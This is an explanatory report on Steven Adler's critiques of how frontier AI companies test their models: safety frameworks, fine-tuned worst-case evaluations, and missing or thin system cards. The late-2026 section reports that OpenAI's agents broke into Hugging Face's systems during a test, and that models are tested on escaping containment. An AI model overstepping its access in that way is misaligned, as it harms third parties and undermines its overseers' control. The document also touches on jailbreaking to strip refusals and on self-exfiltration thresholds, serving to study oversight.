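# Steven Adler's assessments of how frontier AI companies test their models for safety

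## What safety frameworks and system cards are, and how Adler judges them

Steven Adler is an AI safety researcher who worked at OpenAI from December 2020 until late 2024. For part of that time he led the company's dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model can help cause severe harm, for example by assisting with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Since 2025 he has published his own judgments of how OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other developers test their frontier models (the most capable models) before release.

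Adler bases his judgments on two kinds of company document. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. A system card, which some companies call a model card, is the report a company publishes with a particular model on its safety tests and their results. Companies make their promises in the framework, and the system card is the main place where outsiders can look for signs that they kept them.

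### From a trained model to a release

Nobody, including the developer, fully knows what a newly trained model can do, so the developer has to test it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) sketches such tests. In one, biologists with doctorates write instructions for developing a dangerous biological agent, using either a search engine alone or a search engine and a GPT model, and the testers compare the success rates. In another, the testers check whether a model can buy itself extra server space. OpenAI printed an X in place of each percentage because the examples were meant to show the format.

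A model may do poorly on a test like this because it lacks the ability or because the testers failed to draw it out. Elicitation is the effort to bring out the most a model can do, through prompting, tools or further training. One demanding form is task-specific fine-tuning, in which testers train a model further on one dangerous task to see how capable it could become. In 2023, OpenAI promised to test fine-tuned versions of its models because it wanted to know the "worst known case" for each kind of risk.

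The developer then compares the results with a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous ability at which its framework requires safeguards or stops a release. If the model has reached the threshold, the developer adds safeguards, which OpenAI calls "mitigations". It might train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor accounts for misuse, or sell access only to customers it trusts. It then tests the model again with the safeguards. Someone in authority decides whether to release the model, and the developer publishes the system card.

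The order is less strict in practice, since OpenAI also planned to run evaluations during and after training. The research organisation FAR.AI argues in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that readers need results from both rounds of testing, without safeguards and with them. Results without safeguards show what an attacker could get from the model after jailbreaking it (tricking it out of its refusals) or stealing it, while results with safeguards show whether the model refuses. FAR.AI says most companies report only one of the two.

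### OpenAI's 2023 framework

OpenAI released its framework as a beta on 18 December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. The 2023 version has four categories of risk, each with four levels: low, medium, high and critical. "Low" means that the model makes little difference to the risk. For weapons, this means it helps about as much as a textbook or a search engine. The higher levels are defined as follows.

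| Category | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Makes attackers much more productive at key tasks, for example by more than halving the time they need | Finds high-value exploits against hardened targets without human help, or carries out such an operation from a detailed plan | Finds and builds working exploits for unknown flaws in any software, or plans and executes new kinds of attack from a general goal |
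| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Gives existing experts meaningful help in creating a known threat | Lets an expert develop a new kind of threat, or helps anyone with basic training to create a threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, helps anyone at all to create a known one, or completes the whole engineering process without a human |
| Persuasion | Matches typical human writing, such as a newspaper opinion piece | Matches a person able to change opinion across a country | Can convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest |
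| Model autonomy | Chains actions together and acquires resources, or completes well-specified coding tasks | Carries out open-ended machine-learning work that is a significant step towards self-improvement | Survives and copies itself in the wild, steals its own weights, or does AI research fully on its own |

The step from medium to high matters most. In the weapons category, a medium model speeds up specialists, while a high one could put a weapon within reach of a student who has taken an introductory biology course. OpenAI called its levels "speculative" and expected to refine them.

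Each model was to get two scores per category, one before safeguards and one after. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or below after safeguards, and could develop it further only if it scored high or below. OpenAI (2025) restated both rules in a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments. A model that scored high before safeguards could still be released if the safeguards brought its score down to medium or below. Whenever a model scored high before safeguards, OpenAI also had to tighten its security so that nobody could steal the model and run it without the safeguards.

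OpenAI worked through an example with persuasion. The Preparedness team, which runs the evaluations, reports that a newly trained model has reached "high". The chair of an internal Safety Advisory Group accepts the evidence. The team proposes safeguards, the group agrees with the plan, and the chair sends it to OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or someone they name), who approve it. The board sees the documents and lets the decision stand. The team continues testing and finds that the safeguards keep the score at medium. An outside auditor confirms this, and the release goes ahead.

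The advisory group had no veto. OpenAI said leadership could decide without it, and only the board could reverse the decision. So the company that built the model also wrote the tests, graded them and decided what it could do given the results. This is a large part of why it matters whether outsiders can see those results.

The promises in the document vary in firmness, which matters to anyone who wants to hold OpenAI to them. The promise to test fine-tuned versions is fairly plain. OpenAI wrote that it would run its evaluations on base models and on versions fine-tuned for the particular kind of misuse, with no safeguards in place. It would run them "as often as needed", including whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled. The promise of independent audits is softer, because the advisory group would set their frequency. The release rule is strict in two places,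 but a third describes it as something OpenAI was "aiming" for. The clause on visibility promises reports and decisions to the board and to people inside OpenAI, but doesn't mention the public.

### Adler's experience and his newsletter

Adler described four stages of his work at OpenAI in The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, a 2025 podcast interview. He first ran product safety, which meant deciding what customers could use the models for and how to catch violations. He then led GPT-4's deployment from shortly before its training ended to the first approvals for early use. Next he moved to the governance team, where he and Rosie Campbell led the dangerous capability evaluations. He finished with research on AI agents and on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI). MATS's *Steven Adler*, a profile on a research training programme's site, adds that his team also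 tested how well models could do useful AI research, and that OpenAI made many of the team's evaluations public.

Adler's Substack newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, covers much more than how companies test their models. In the spring and summer of 2025, he also wrote there about competition between the United States and China, state AI bills, and his own experiments on whether ChatGPT still flattered its users. His old job bears most directly on his assessments of company testing.

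### Promises against published evidence

Adler compares what a company has committed to in writing with what it has published about its models, to see whether the published material shows that it kept the commitment. In his post *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, for example, he calls OpenAI's commitment to test task-specific versions "truly laudable and great", but after reviewing the public reports he finds it unclear whether OpenAI is following through. He was also conditional in press comments that Goldbach (2025) reproduced in a blog post that April: "if it is not following through on this commitment, the public deserves to know."

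Comparing a company's safety framework with its published reports can show that the company promised a test and that the reports contain no evidence of it, but not that the company never ran the test. Adler does not go so far as to claim that OpenAI never did. OpenAI might have fine-tuned a model on a dangerous task and left the result out because it didn't want to describe it publicly. The visibility clause in its 2023 framework would have allowed this, since it covers only the board and the staff.

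A company's silence about a test is still some evidence that it didn't run it. In the article Goldbach reproduced, people familiar with such tests described them as expensive because they take outside experts, purpose-built data sets, engineers' time and computing power. A company that had promised such a test and paid for it would have an obvious reason to mention it, so a missing result is more suspicious than it would be for a cheap routine check. But this is a guess about motives, and a company could have reasons for discretion that outweigh the credit. It is fair to ask OpenAI whether it ran the test, and answering would cost it very little compared with the test itself.

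Another weakness of the method is that it works only where a company has promised something definite. METR, a third-party evaluator (an outside organisation that tests a company's models or checks its safety claims), compared the frameworks of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve contained some accountability commitment. Only seven contained commitments on eliciting a model's full capabilities, and nine on when or how often to evaluate; xAI's framework had neither. So a search for broken promises about elicitation can embarrass OpenAI, which promised a lot, but will find nothing against a developer that made no such promises.

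Adler seems aware of this. He credits OpenAI with being the only company to have committed to task-specific testing, and he argues separately that every leading developer should do it. That second claim is about what good testing requires, so he needs to defend it on grounds other than whether a company has kept its commitments.

Because of his inside experience, Adler knows which questions to ask and what a serious answer would look like. He also knows things that no system card would contain. For instance, he told The Cognitive Revolution that when a rival developer allowed some use of its models without a certain guardrail, this was "a meaningful consideration" in whether OpenAI would allow it too. That account concerns product rules rather than dangerous capability evaluations, and it rests on his word. But anyone can check his comparison of companies' promises with their reports by reading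 the same documents.

Adler's inside view of OpenAI ends in late 2024. He assesses OpenAI models developed after that as an outsider, as he always has with models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI.

He is also an open critic. When he announced his departure in January 2025, he called the race to AGI "a very risky gamble, with huge downside", as Fortune (2025) reported. A few months later he was one of twelve former employees who filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, arguing that the company should stay under the control of its nonprofit. Having spent part of his career building these evaluations, he may well be inclined to think that companies should do more of them. But he discloses his former job in the post on task-specific testing, and praises OpenAI's commitment there before questioning whether the company followed through. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed him for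 The Cognitive Revolution, found him even-handed and at times charitable towards his old employer. His background gives readers a reason to check his quotations and how he interprets them, but it is a poor reason to dismiss claims they can verify.

### From voluntary promises to legal duties

When Adler began publishing these assessments in early 2025, the frameworks were voluntary. Companies had started to issue them in September 2023, and sixteen agreed to do so at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, with four more joining later. A company that ignored its own framework broke a promise, but no AI-specific law required it to have one. By late 2026 some of this has become binding. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, as quoted by METR. The framework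 must cover how the developer defines and assesses its thresholds for catastrophic risk, though the developer still chooses the thresholds. In the European Union, the AI Act has since August 2025 required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce their risks. The accompanying Code of Practice, which companies may sign as a way of meeting those duties, calls for measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The words "comply with" in the Californian law matter most for Adler's method, because a developer covered by the law can now breach it by departing from its published framework, and a regulator may be able to demand the test records that Adler has had to do without.

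## Testing the most dangerous version of a model

Companies usually test a general-purpose model, sometimes with its refusals removed. In his 2025 post *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, Adler argues that they should also test versions trained specially for a dangerous task, such as designing a new bioweapon, because these show how capable someone could make the model at that task. He writes that companies that skip these versions are underestimating the risks.

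### Why a general model's score can mislead

A general model may do badly at a dangerous task only because nobody trained it for it. Further training on similar problems may raise its score, just as fine-tuning a model on a business's documents can make it better at that business's work. The April 2025 press article that carried Adler's comments reported that OpenAI had seen this with GPT-4o, which could perform a certain biological task only after fine-tuning.

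Others besides the developer could do that training. Any model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which together make up the model) could be stolen. The thieves could then train the model on anything, and the developer's refusals and account monitoring wouldn't stop them. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can do the same. Customers can also train the model if the developer sells fine-tuning access, although the developer can then inspect what they train on. Sawers (2026) reported in May that OpenAI had begun winding down much of its fine-tuning offer.

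So a test without fine-tuning can understate what an attacker could get from the model. In a hypothetical example, a company gives its model 100 questions about fixing failed steps in growing a pathogen, and sets its capability threshold at 60 correct answers.

| Version the company tests | Invented score | Threshold of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| The model as released, with refusals | 4 | Below |
| Refusals removed | 38 | Below |
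| Refusals removed, with the best prompts and tools | 49 | Below |
| Fine-tuned on similar problems, with the same prompts and tools | 71 | Above |

A company that stops at the third row will report that its model is safely below the threshold. The company in the fourth row releases the same model and keeps the fine-tuned version internal, but it learns what a thief could make from the weights. Before release, it can then protect the weights better or refuse to sell fine-tuning on biology.

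The score of 71 might overstate the danger from some attackers. A frontier developer can hire virologists and pay for a good training set, as a hostile state probably could, but a small group with stolen weights may manage neither. The company still has to decide which attackers it is worried about, and it can use the fine-tuned model's score as a rough estimate of what the best equipped of them could achieve.

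### Versions that do not exist yet

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, supported Adler in a comment on the post. He recalled telling colleagues in 2022, when his team was starting dangerous capability evaluations, that the effort would be "worse than useless" unless fine-tuning eventually became an important part of it. He wrote that they agreed and planned to use weaker methods in the meantime. Almost three years later, he was surprised and a bit sad that fine-tuning still wasn't the norm.

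Kokotajlo's phrase "worse than useless" seems too strong as a general verdict on weak elicitation. If the general model in the example had scored 65, nobody would have needed to fine-tune it to know that it had crossed the threshold. Weak elicitation does harm when the result is reassuring, and the phrase makes sense if companies treat such a result as permission to release a model they would otherwise have held back.

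Another commenter objected that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist yet when the company releases it. Fine-tuning is only one way to improve a model. Another is better scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools and memory and lets it work through long tasks. People keep improving scaffolding after release, so no test beforehand can find the model's maximum capability.

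Adler agreed with most of this, but replied that companies sometimes have versions specialised for a domain internally and don't seem to be testing even those. He added that it is reasonable to think these versions might outperform the general model. In other words, being unable to test next year's version is a poor excuse for ignoring one that already exists. The objection also gives companies a reason to treat every score as a minimum, which strengthens the case for thorough elicitation.

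### Other companies and cheaper steps

Adler's post includes a chart comparing the companies, in which only OpenAI had committed to task-specific testing. Anthropic went part of the way by testing "safety-off" variants, according to *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to*, a summary of company frameworks. It does so because a bad actor might steal the weights and fine-tune the safety training away. This corresponds to the second or third row of the table. Removing a model's refusals reveals abilities it already has, while training it on the task may give it new ones.

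Adler argues that companies unwilling or unable to run the full test today can still make many partial improvements. His reply about specialised versions suggests an obvious one. A company that already has such a version could test it, since it has already paid for the training.

A company can also allow for the missing test when it interprets its results. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, recommends a "safety buffer" in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025). The company makes a conservative estimate of how many points better elicitation would add, and adds them to the score. With a buffer of 15 points, the invented score of 49 becomes 64 and the company treats the model as dangerous. Anthropic has a similar rule. If it can't show that a model is far enough below a threshold, it treats the model as above it, as it did with Claude Opus 4. A buffer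 takes much less work than fine-tuning, but somebody has to guess its size, and the best evidence for that would come from fine-tuning a few models and seeing how much their scores rise.

### OpenAI's promise and its reports

Adler's doubt about OpenAI depends on what it promised in 2023, and he read that commitment correctly. In its section on evaluations, OpenAI promised to test fine-tuned versions of its models as well as base models with tailored prompts. The wording is a little looser where OpenAI explains its risk categories. There it says that "fine-tuning or other domain-specific enhancements" may bring out more of a model's ability, and it counts tailored prompts among the enhancements, so that passage alone might let OpenAI use tailored prompts without fine-tuning.

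OpenAI's reports offered only limited evidence that the company had kept the commitment. According to the press article that quoted Adler, OpenAI's report on o3-mini, a model released in January 2025, mentioned the fine-tuned GPT-4o result, but OpenAI had never reported how o1 or o3-mini would score after fine-tuning. The published result was roughly the right kind, but it was for an older and weaker model.

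The gap mattered for o3-mini because OpenAI rated the model medium in its system card for persuasion, for model autonomy, and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Medium was the highest rating OpenAI's rules allowed for a release, so a fine-tuned version that reached high in any of those categories would have triggered the framework's stricter requirements.

Stein-Perlman is blunter than Adler and says OpenAI "ignored" the fine-tuning part of its old framework, but the public reports alone are not enough to establish that.

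### The April 2025 rewrite

On 15 April 2025 OpenAI published Version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) noted that these were the framework's first changes since December 2023. The new version differs from the old one on most of the points that matter here.

| Clause | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned versions | Test versions fine-tuned for the particular misuse, without safeguards | Fit the testing to the access OpenAI expects attackers to have, "e.g. doing finetuning if the weights will be released" |
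| Other elicitation | Tailored prompts on base models | Most capable settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the best scaffolding available |
| Tracked risks | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; model autonomy | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High and critical |
| Release rule | Medium or below after safeguards | High models may go out once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
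| Rivals' releases | No clause | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones |

Some thresholds became easier to reach and others harder. In biology, a model used to count as high if it helped an expert develop any new kind of threat. Now the new threat must be highly dangerous, and the model then counts as critical. In cybersecurity, critical became easier to reach, because a model no longer has to find working exploits across all software, only in "many hardened real-world critical systems". In self-improvement, critical became harder to reach. It used to require a model that could do AI research fully on its own, for example by finding a way to double computing efficiency. Now it requires a superhuman research agent, or several months in which OpenAI makes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Zvi Mowshowitz,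 who writes a newsletter on AI, estimated in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025) that probably at least four generations of models would go by before anyone could confirm the second condition.

OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats, along with parts of the old autonomy category, into a set of "research categories" that it studies without full thresholds. It removed persuasion from the framework altogether, arguing that persuasion needs society-wide answers and doesn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) cite an unnamed safety researcher who said this seemed reasonable because persuasion is hard to test before release. Mowshowitz objected that a persuasive enough model could talk people out of stopping it,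 so the harm might be irreversible even though it builds slowly.

Goldman and Kahn reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models, having earlier ruled out anything above medium. This is a smaller change than it looks, because the old limit applied only to a model's risk after safeguards. The difference is that OpenAI no longer has to score the model with its safeguards in place.

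The clause on rivals drew some of the angriest reactions. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, said "the race to the bottom is speeding up". To use the clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival has released such a system, judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce it publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. Stein-Perlman thought the clause was good on paper, because it would make OpenAI admit to lowering its safeguards, but he didn't trust OpenAI to stay more protective than the rival.

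### Was OpenAI "quietly reducing its safety commitments"?

Within a day of OpenAI rewriting its Preparedness Framework, Adler objected on X that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. Goldman and Kahn reported that he also wrote, "I'm overall happy to see the Preparedness Framework updated," and said the update was probably a lot of work and wasn't strictly required.

On fine-tuning, "reducing" is accurate, because OpenAI replaced a promise that covered all of its evaluations with an example that covers models with published weights. "Quietly" is also accurate, because OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), lists six improvements and doesn't mention fine-tuned versions. Mowshowitz separately warned readers that the change log in the framework itself was incomplete and that they shouldn't rely on it.

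OpenAI did explain many of its other changes. It was releasing improved models more often, so it wanted automated evaluations that could keep up, with slower expert "deep dives" to check them. It dropped the low and medium levels because they had not affected its decisions. For fine-tuning, it gave only the general principle in the table, that testers should assume the access real attackers would have.

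That principle is sensible if outsiders can reach a model only through OpenAI's own service and can't fine-tune it there, because a fine-tuned score then describes something they can't build. A thief, however, could fine-tune a stolen model, and the framework's protection against theft is circular. OpenAI requires stronger security once a model reaches the high threshold, but it decides whether a closed model has reached that threshold with tests that need not include fine-tuning. The model in the invented example would score 49, count as below high, and get weaker security, even though a thief could fine-tune it to score 71.

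OpenAI could avoid this circularity by fine-tuning the model during the test, or by applying the stronger security to every frontier model regardless of its test scores. Mowshowitz favours something close to the second option, and says a company building models like GPT-5 should already be taking most of those precautions.

A footnote in the new framework bears on Adler's point about specialised versions. OpenAI says that when it fine-tunes a model it has already found to be below high, the result will ordinarily need no further safety measures, unless there is reason to believe its abilities have increased significantly. This seems fine for a version tuned to write friendlier emails. The exception ought to apply to a version tuned on virology, but this depends on someone at OpenAI recognising that it does.

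Stein-Perlman called the new framework "clearly better but underspecified". He thought OpenAI was reasoning more clearly about how tests and safeguards fit together, and he welcomed its attention to the internal use of misaligned models (ones that pursue goals their developers didn't intend). But the phrase "sufficiently minimize" sets no standard of proof, and he couldn't tell whether the biology threshold meant helping 0.01% of novices to make a weapon or all of them. His verdict is compatible with Adler's, because OpenAI improved the document's structure but also removed one of the few promises that an outsider could try to check.

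### The gpt-oss study

A few months later, OpenAI ran a test very close to Adler's. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss, a pair of models with published weights, along with a study of how dangerous an attacker could make the larger one. OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned that model to be as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating threats, with access to web browsing. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking challenges. They then compared the fine-tuned model with other companies' open models and with OpenAI's own closed model, o3.

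The fine-tuned versions did worse than o3 overall. According to o3's system card, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group had already determined that o3 was below the high threshold in all three tracked categories, so the researchers concluded that gpt-oss was below it too. They also found that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological abilities available from open models, without advancing the frontier much. OpenAI cited these results among its reasons for releasing the model.

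This is good evidence that the test is practical, at least for a company with OpenAI's resources, and that OpenAI followed its new clause when it applied. It is weaker evidence about the promise Adler was asking about, because that promise also covered OpenAI's closed models, which were its most capable. The conclusion about gpt-oss also depends on OpenAI having judged o3 correctly.

### OpenAI's rules in late 2026

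In the April 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the document again before any of its models reached the critical level. By August 2026, it had little time left to do so. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the critical level for cybersecurity. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

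On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra its first critical model. The announcement, *Path to Astra*, still linked to the April 2025 post as the framework in force, so the expected update had apparently not come in time. Under that version, OpenAI can leave tests of fine-tuned versions out of its evaluations of a closed model like Astra.

Accounts also differ on who now does OpenAI's testing. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, while OpenAI says the team remains. In OpenAI's favor, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked it first for risk assessment, crediting its broad set of evaluations and its work with outside testers. But a company can run more kinds of tests than its rivals without pushing each one as far as Adler wants.

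The changes OpenAI has announced since then mostly concern what a model might do by itself. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to customers. The company trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of their containment. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety standards. These demanding measures directly address the Hugging Face incident, but Adler's test concerns what a person could turn the model into.

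The missing test matters less for Astra's cyber abilities than it did for o3-mini, because no fine-tuned result could put Astra in a higher category than critical. It matters most when OpenAI finds that a closed model is below a threshold, because the April 2025 wording still lets OpenAI stop at the third row of the table.

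## Missing, late and thin safety reports

Outsiders can ask which version of a model a company tested only if the company has published something about its tests. In 2025, several companies released powerful models with no system card, or with one that came weeks later or gave little detail. Critics often made these complaints together, but each failure hurts readers in a different way.

When a company publishes no safety report, outsiders can't tell whether it ran any dangerous capability evaluations, let alone how the model did. *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who wondered which tests xAI had run on the model, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results called for more safeguards.

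A late report may answer all of this, but by then customers have built products on the model and anyone who wanted to misuse it has had weeks to try. The delay also makes it harder to know whether the company tested the model before deciding to release it, because results published in the sixth week after release could come from tests run in the fourth.

A safety report can come out on time and still give too little detail for readers to check its conclusion. Meta publicly described its weapons tests on Llama 3.1 in one sentence, which said that it had found no "meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities". Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that readers can't tell from this whether Meta tested the model with or without its safeguards.

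### Four releases in 2025

| Model | Release | Report | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February | System card on 25 February | Rated the model medium risk and promised a card later |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | Short model card on 16 April | Called the first release experimental, and promised fuller reports later |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April | No system card | Said it was not a frontier model |
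| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July | Model card dated 20 August | None; xAI did not answer Fortune's questions |

Deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, is the mildest case. OpenAI announced a medium risk rating at release, when only subscribers on its most expensive plan could use the product, and published the evidence 23 days later. But medium was the highest rating at which OpenAI would release a model, so the evidence was worth seeing on the first day.

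Google's safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro was late and thin. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* noted that the launch announcement didn't contain the word "safety". The model card came three weeks after the launch. Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that an AI governance expert called it "meager" and "worrisome".

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) says the company would publish one detailed technical report per model family, with the next to follow after it made the 2.5 series generally available. The detailed report would therefore appear only once the largest number of people could already use the models. Google would publish reports on dangerous capabilities separately at regular intervals, with one "coming soon". *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that 60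 British lawmakers signed an open letter in August accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments it made at the Seoul summit.

Other people made those criticisms of Google. Adler commented to TechCrunch on GPT-4.1 in April and on xAI in July. In *Are We Ready for a ‘DeepSeek for Bioweapons’?* (2025), his May article for Lawfare, he also complained that some developers had released no such testing when they launched a frontier model, but he didn't say which ones.

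### Was GPT-4.1 a frontier model?

Adler told TechCrunch that system cards are the industry's main tool for transparency and for describing what safety testing a company did. He said the commitments to publish them were voluntary, so each company could decide whether and when to do so. He didn't accuse OpenAI of breaking a promise.

OpenAI replied that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and would therefore not get its own system card. Whether that is a good answer depends first on what OpenAI had promised. At the White House in July 2023, several leading companies, including OpenAI, promised to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the current state of the art. If "current" means July 2023, OpenAI owed a report, because GPT-4.1 was better than the best models of that time, but if it means the time of each release, OpenAI probably didn't owe one.

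The second reading seems more natural, since a promise about frontier models should cover whichever models are most advanced at the time. On the evidence from April 2025, GPT-4.1 was behind the frontier. In *GPT-4.1 Is a Mini Upgrade*, Zvi Mowshowitz described its results on one outside benchmark as middling, with Gemini 2.5 Pro in the lead, and it scored below OpenAI's own o3-mini on a test of following instructions. The Seoul commitments of 2024, which include transparency about risk assessments, also concern frontier AI, so they raise the same question.

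OpenAI's reply is less convincing as a reason for publishing nothing. On its launch page, *GPT-4.1*, OpenAI reported that human graders preferred websites made by the new model to GPT-4o's 80% of the time. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* reported that the model scored 21.4 points higher than GPT-4o on a software engineering benchmark. A developer replacing GPT-4o with a more capable model would reasonably want to know whether it was also more willing to help with something dangerous.

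Mowshowitz thought the added risk was very small, given what was already on the market. But he pointed out that a cheaper and faster model can make some kinds of misuse practical for the first time, and that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether its usual safeguards worked on this model. It bothered him that OpenAI hadn't written even one sentence saying it had run its tests and found no new risk. He assumed its testers were busy with o3 and o4-mini, which OpenAI released two days later with a full system card.

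OpenAI did publish some scores for GPT-4.1 in May, on a web page that compares how its models handle harmful requests, jailbreaks and factual questions. The page doesn't cover dangerous capability evaluations. OpenAI also still decided which of its models counted as "frontier". In Lawfare, Adler argued that rules should define the models they cover by objective inputs, such as the computing power used to build them, because otherwise developers may decide which models count.

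### Six weeks of Grok 4

When xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report, Adler told TechCrunch that he was concerned when companies didn't follow standard practices such as publishing the results of dangerous capability evaluations. He thought governments and the public deserved to know how companies were handling the risks. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied to critics on X that the company had run such evaluations, but he didn't give the results, which Adler thought companies should publish.

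xAI published the results in August in its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025). With its safeguards removed, the version of Grok 4 that xAI sells to developers scored 60% on a test of practical virology, and the version on its website scored 71%. Human experts score 22%. On finding mistakes in biological lab protocols, the two versions scored 47% and 44%, against 38% for experts. xAI named biology as its area of highest concern. These tests measure knowledge, and xAI was right to add that a high score doesn't by itself mean more risk. But the public had already been using Grok 4 for six weeks with no published account of these abilities.

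xAI also reported that Grok 4 answered at most 1% of plainly harmful requests, even when its testers used jailbreaks. It measured this on the products "now available to our customers", which included a refusal policy in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation). According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, xAI apparently added those instructions in late August. xAI itself wrote that including the policy greatly reduces the rate of harmful answers, so the model must have been more willing to help without it. If the instructions were new, the 1% describes the product of late August, and there is no published figure for the one that people were using in July.

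The same critic noticed that xAI had set a limit for its models of answering fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted queries", but hadn't stated whether Grok 4 met it. The 1% figure would meet the limit, but Grok 4 complied 14% of the time on a separate test of harmful tasks that the model carries out with tools, which would exceed it. xAI didn't explain which requests counted as restricted.

### Claude Opus 4 as a warning

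Anthropic published a long system card for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Adler called the amount of documentation impressive, especially compared with developers who had published nothing, but he was more worried about the findings than the reporting. Anthropic could not rule out that the model would "significantly help" relatively ordinary people make or obtain bioweapons and use them, beyond what they could do with a search engine. Among other things, it tested whether the model could help someone with an undergraduate science background write a complete plan for making such a weapon, and whether the model could help acquire the materials.

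Anthropic's phrase "cannot rule out" describes the limits of its evidence. Adler quotes it accurately, but he also calls Opus 4 the first model to "demonstrate" a certain level of bioweapons capability, which goes further than Anthropic did. He considers that Anthropic might be mistaken, noting that few people want to attack others with a bioweapon and that laboratory materials may be harder to get than the knowledge. But he thinks this is unlikely and takes no comfort in assuming it.

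Adler's main inference is that other companies would soon have models similar to Opus 4. He argues that Anthropic had no secret technique, and notes that DeepSeek had roughly matched OpenAI's o1 four months after OpenAI previewed it. He expected some of these companies to take fewer precautions than Anthropic because safety practices were voluntary. The worst case, which his title refers to, is a model as capable as Opus 4 that anyone can download, from a developer outside American jurisdiction.

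The first part of this came true within about three months. By the time Zach Stein-Perlman reviewed the companies' claims in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all said that their strongest models might have dangerous biological capabilities. These models were all closed, so we can't tell from them how soon a downloadable one would follow.

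Stein-Perlman also found the uneven precautions that Adler had predicted. All four companies now relied on safeguards to keep their models safe, so readers needed evidence that these worked. He thought Anthropic and OpenAI had each published a reasonable outline of their defences against misuse and decent evidence that these were robust, but not a full case for safety. Google DeepMind had published almost nothing about its defences. xAI wrote that it had deployed "filters" but didn't describe them or say how well they worked, and Stein-Perlman found that its model still answered direct questions about making the nerve agent sarin. He acknowledged that xAI might have intended the filters to be narrow.

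He was more critical of the companies' protection against theft. xAI claimed that it could keep a motivated non-state actor from stealing its critical model information, which he found very implausible. He believed Google DeepMind's more modest claim but thought the level of security it described was too low for its current models. OpenAI wrote that it had "sufficiently minimized" the risk but gave no substantive support for this.

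Anthropic's security claim was the most detailed and could be criticised most precisely. Its standard doesn't cover insiders who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the model's weights. Anthropic added that exclusion just before it had to meet the standard, and Stein-Perlman presumes it couldn't have met the earlier version. Adler had made the same complaint in Lawfare, writing that Anthropic appeared to have reduced its security commitments just in time to comply with them. He also doubted that Anthropic had tested the model to its full limits.

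Anthropic received this criticism partly because it had written its standard down. Stein-Perlman could only guess how secure OpenAI was. Counting the specific faults critics find would therefore make the more open companies look worse.

### Results before and after safeguards

Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI published their paper in March 2025, before three of the four releases in the table. They reviewed what companies had reported about slightly older models and ran a small experiment to support their case for reporting results both with and without safeguards. They tested four models' knowledge of dangerous chemistry with about 400 multiple-choice questions mild enough that the models almost never refused. To test how often the models would share that knowledge, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe, and had another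 model grade the answers.

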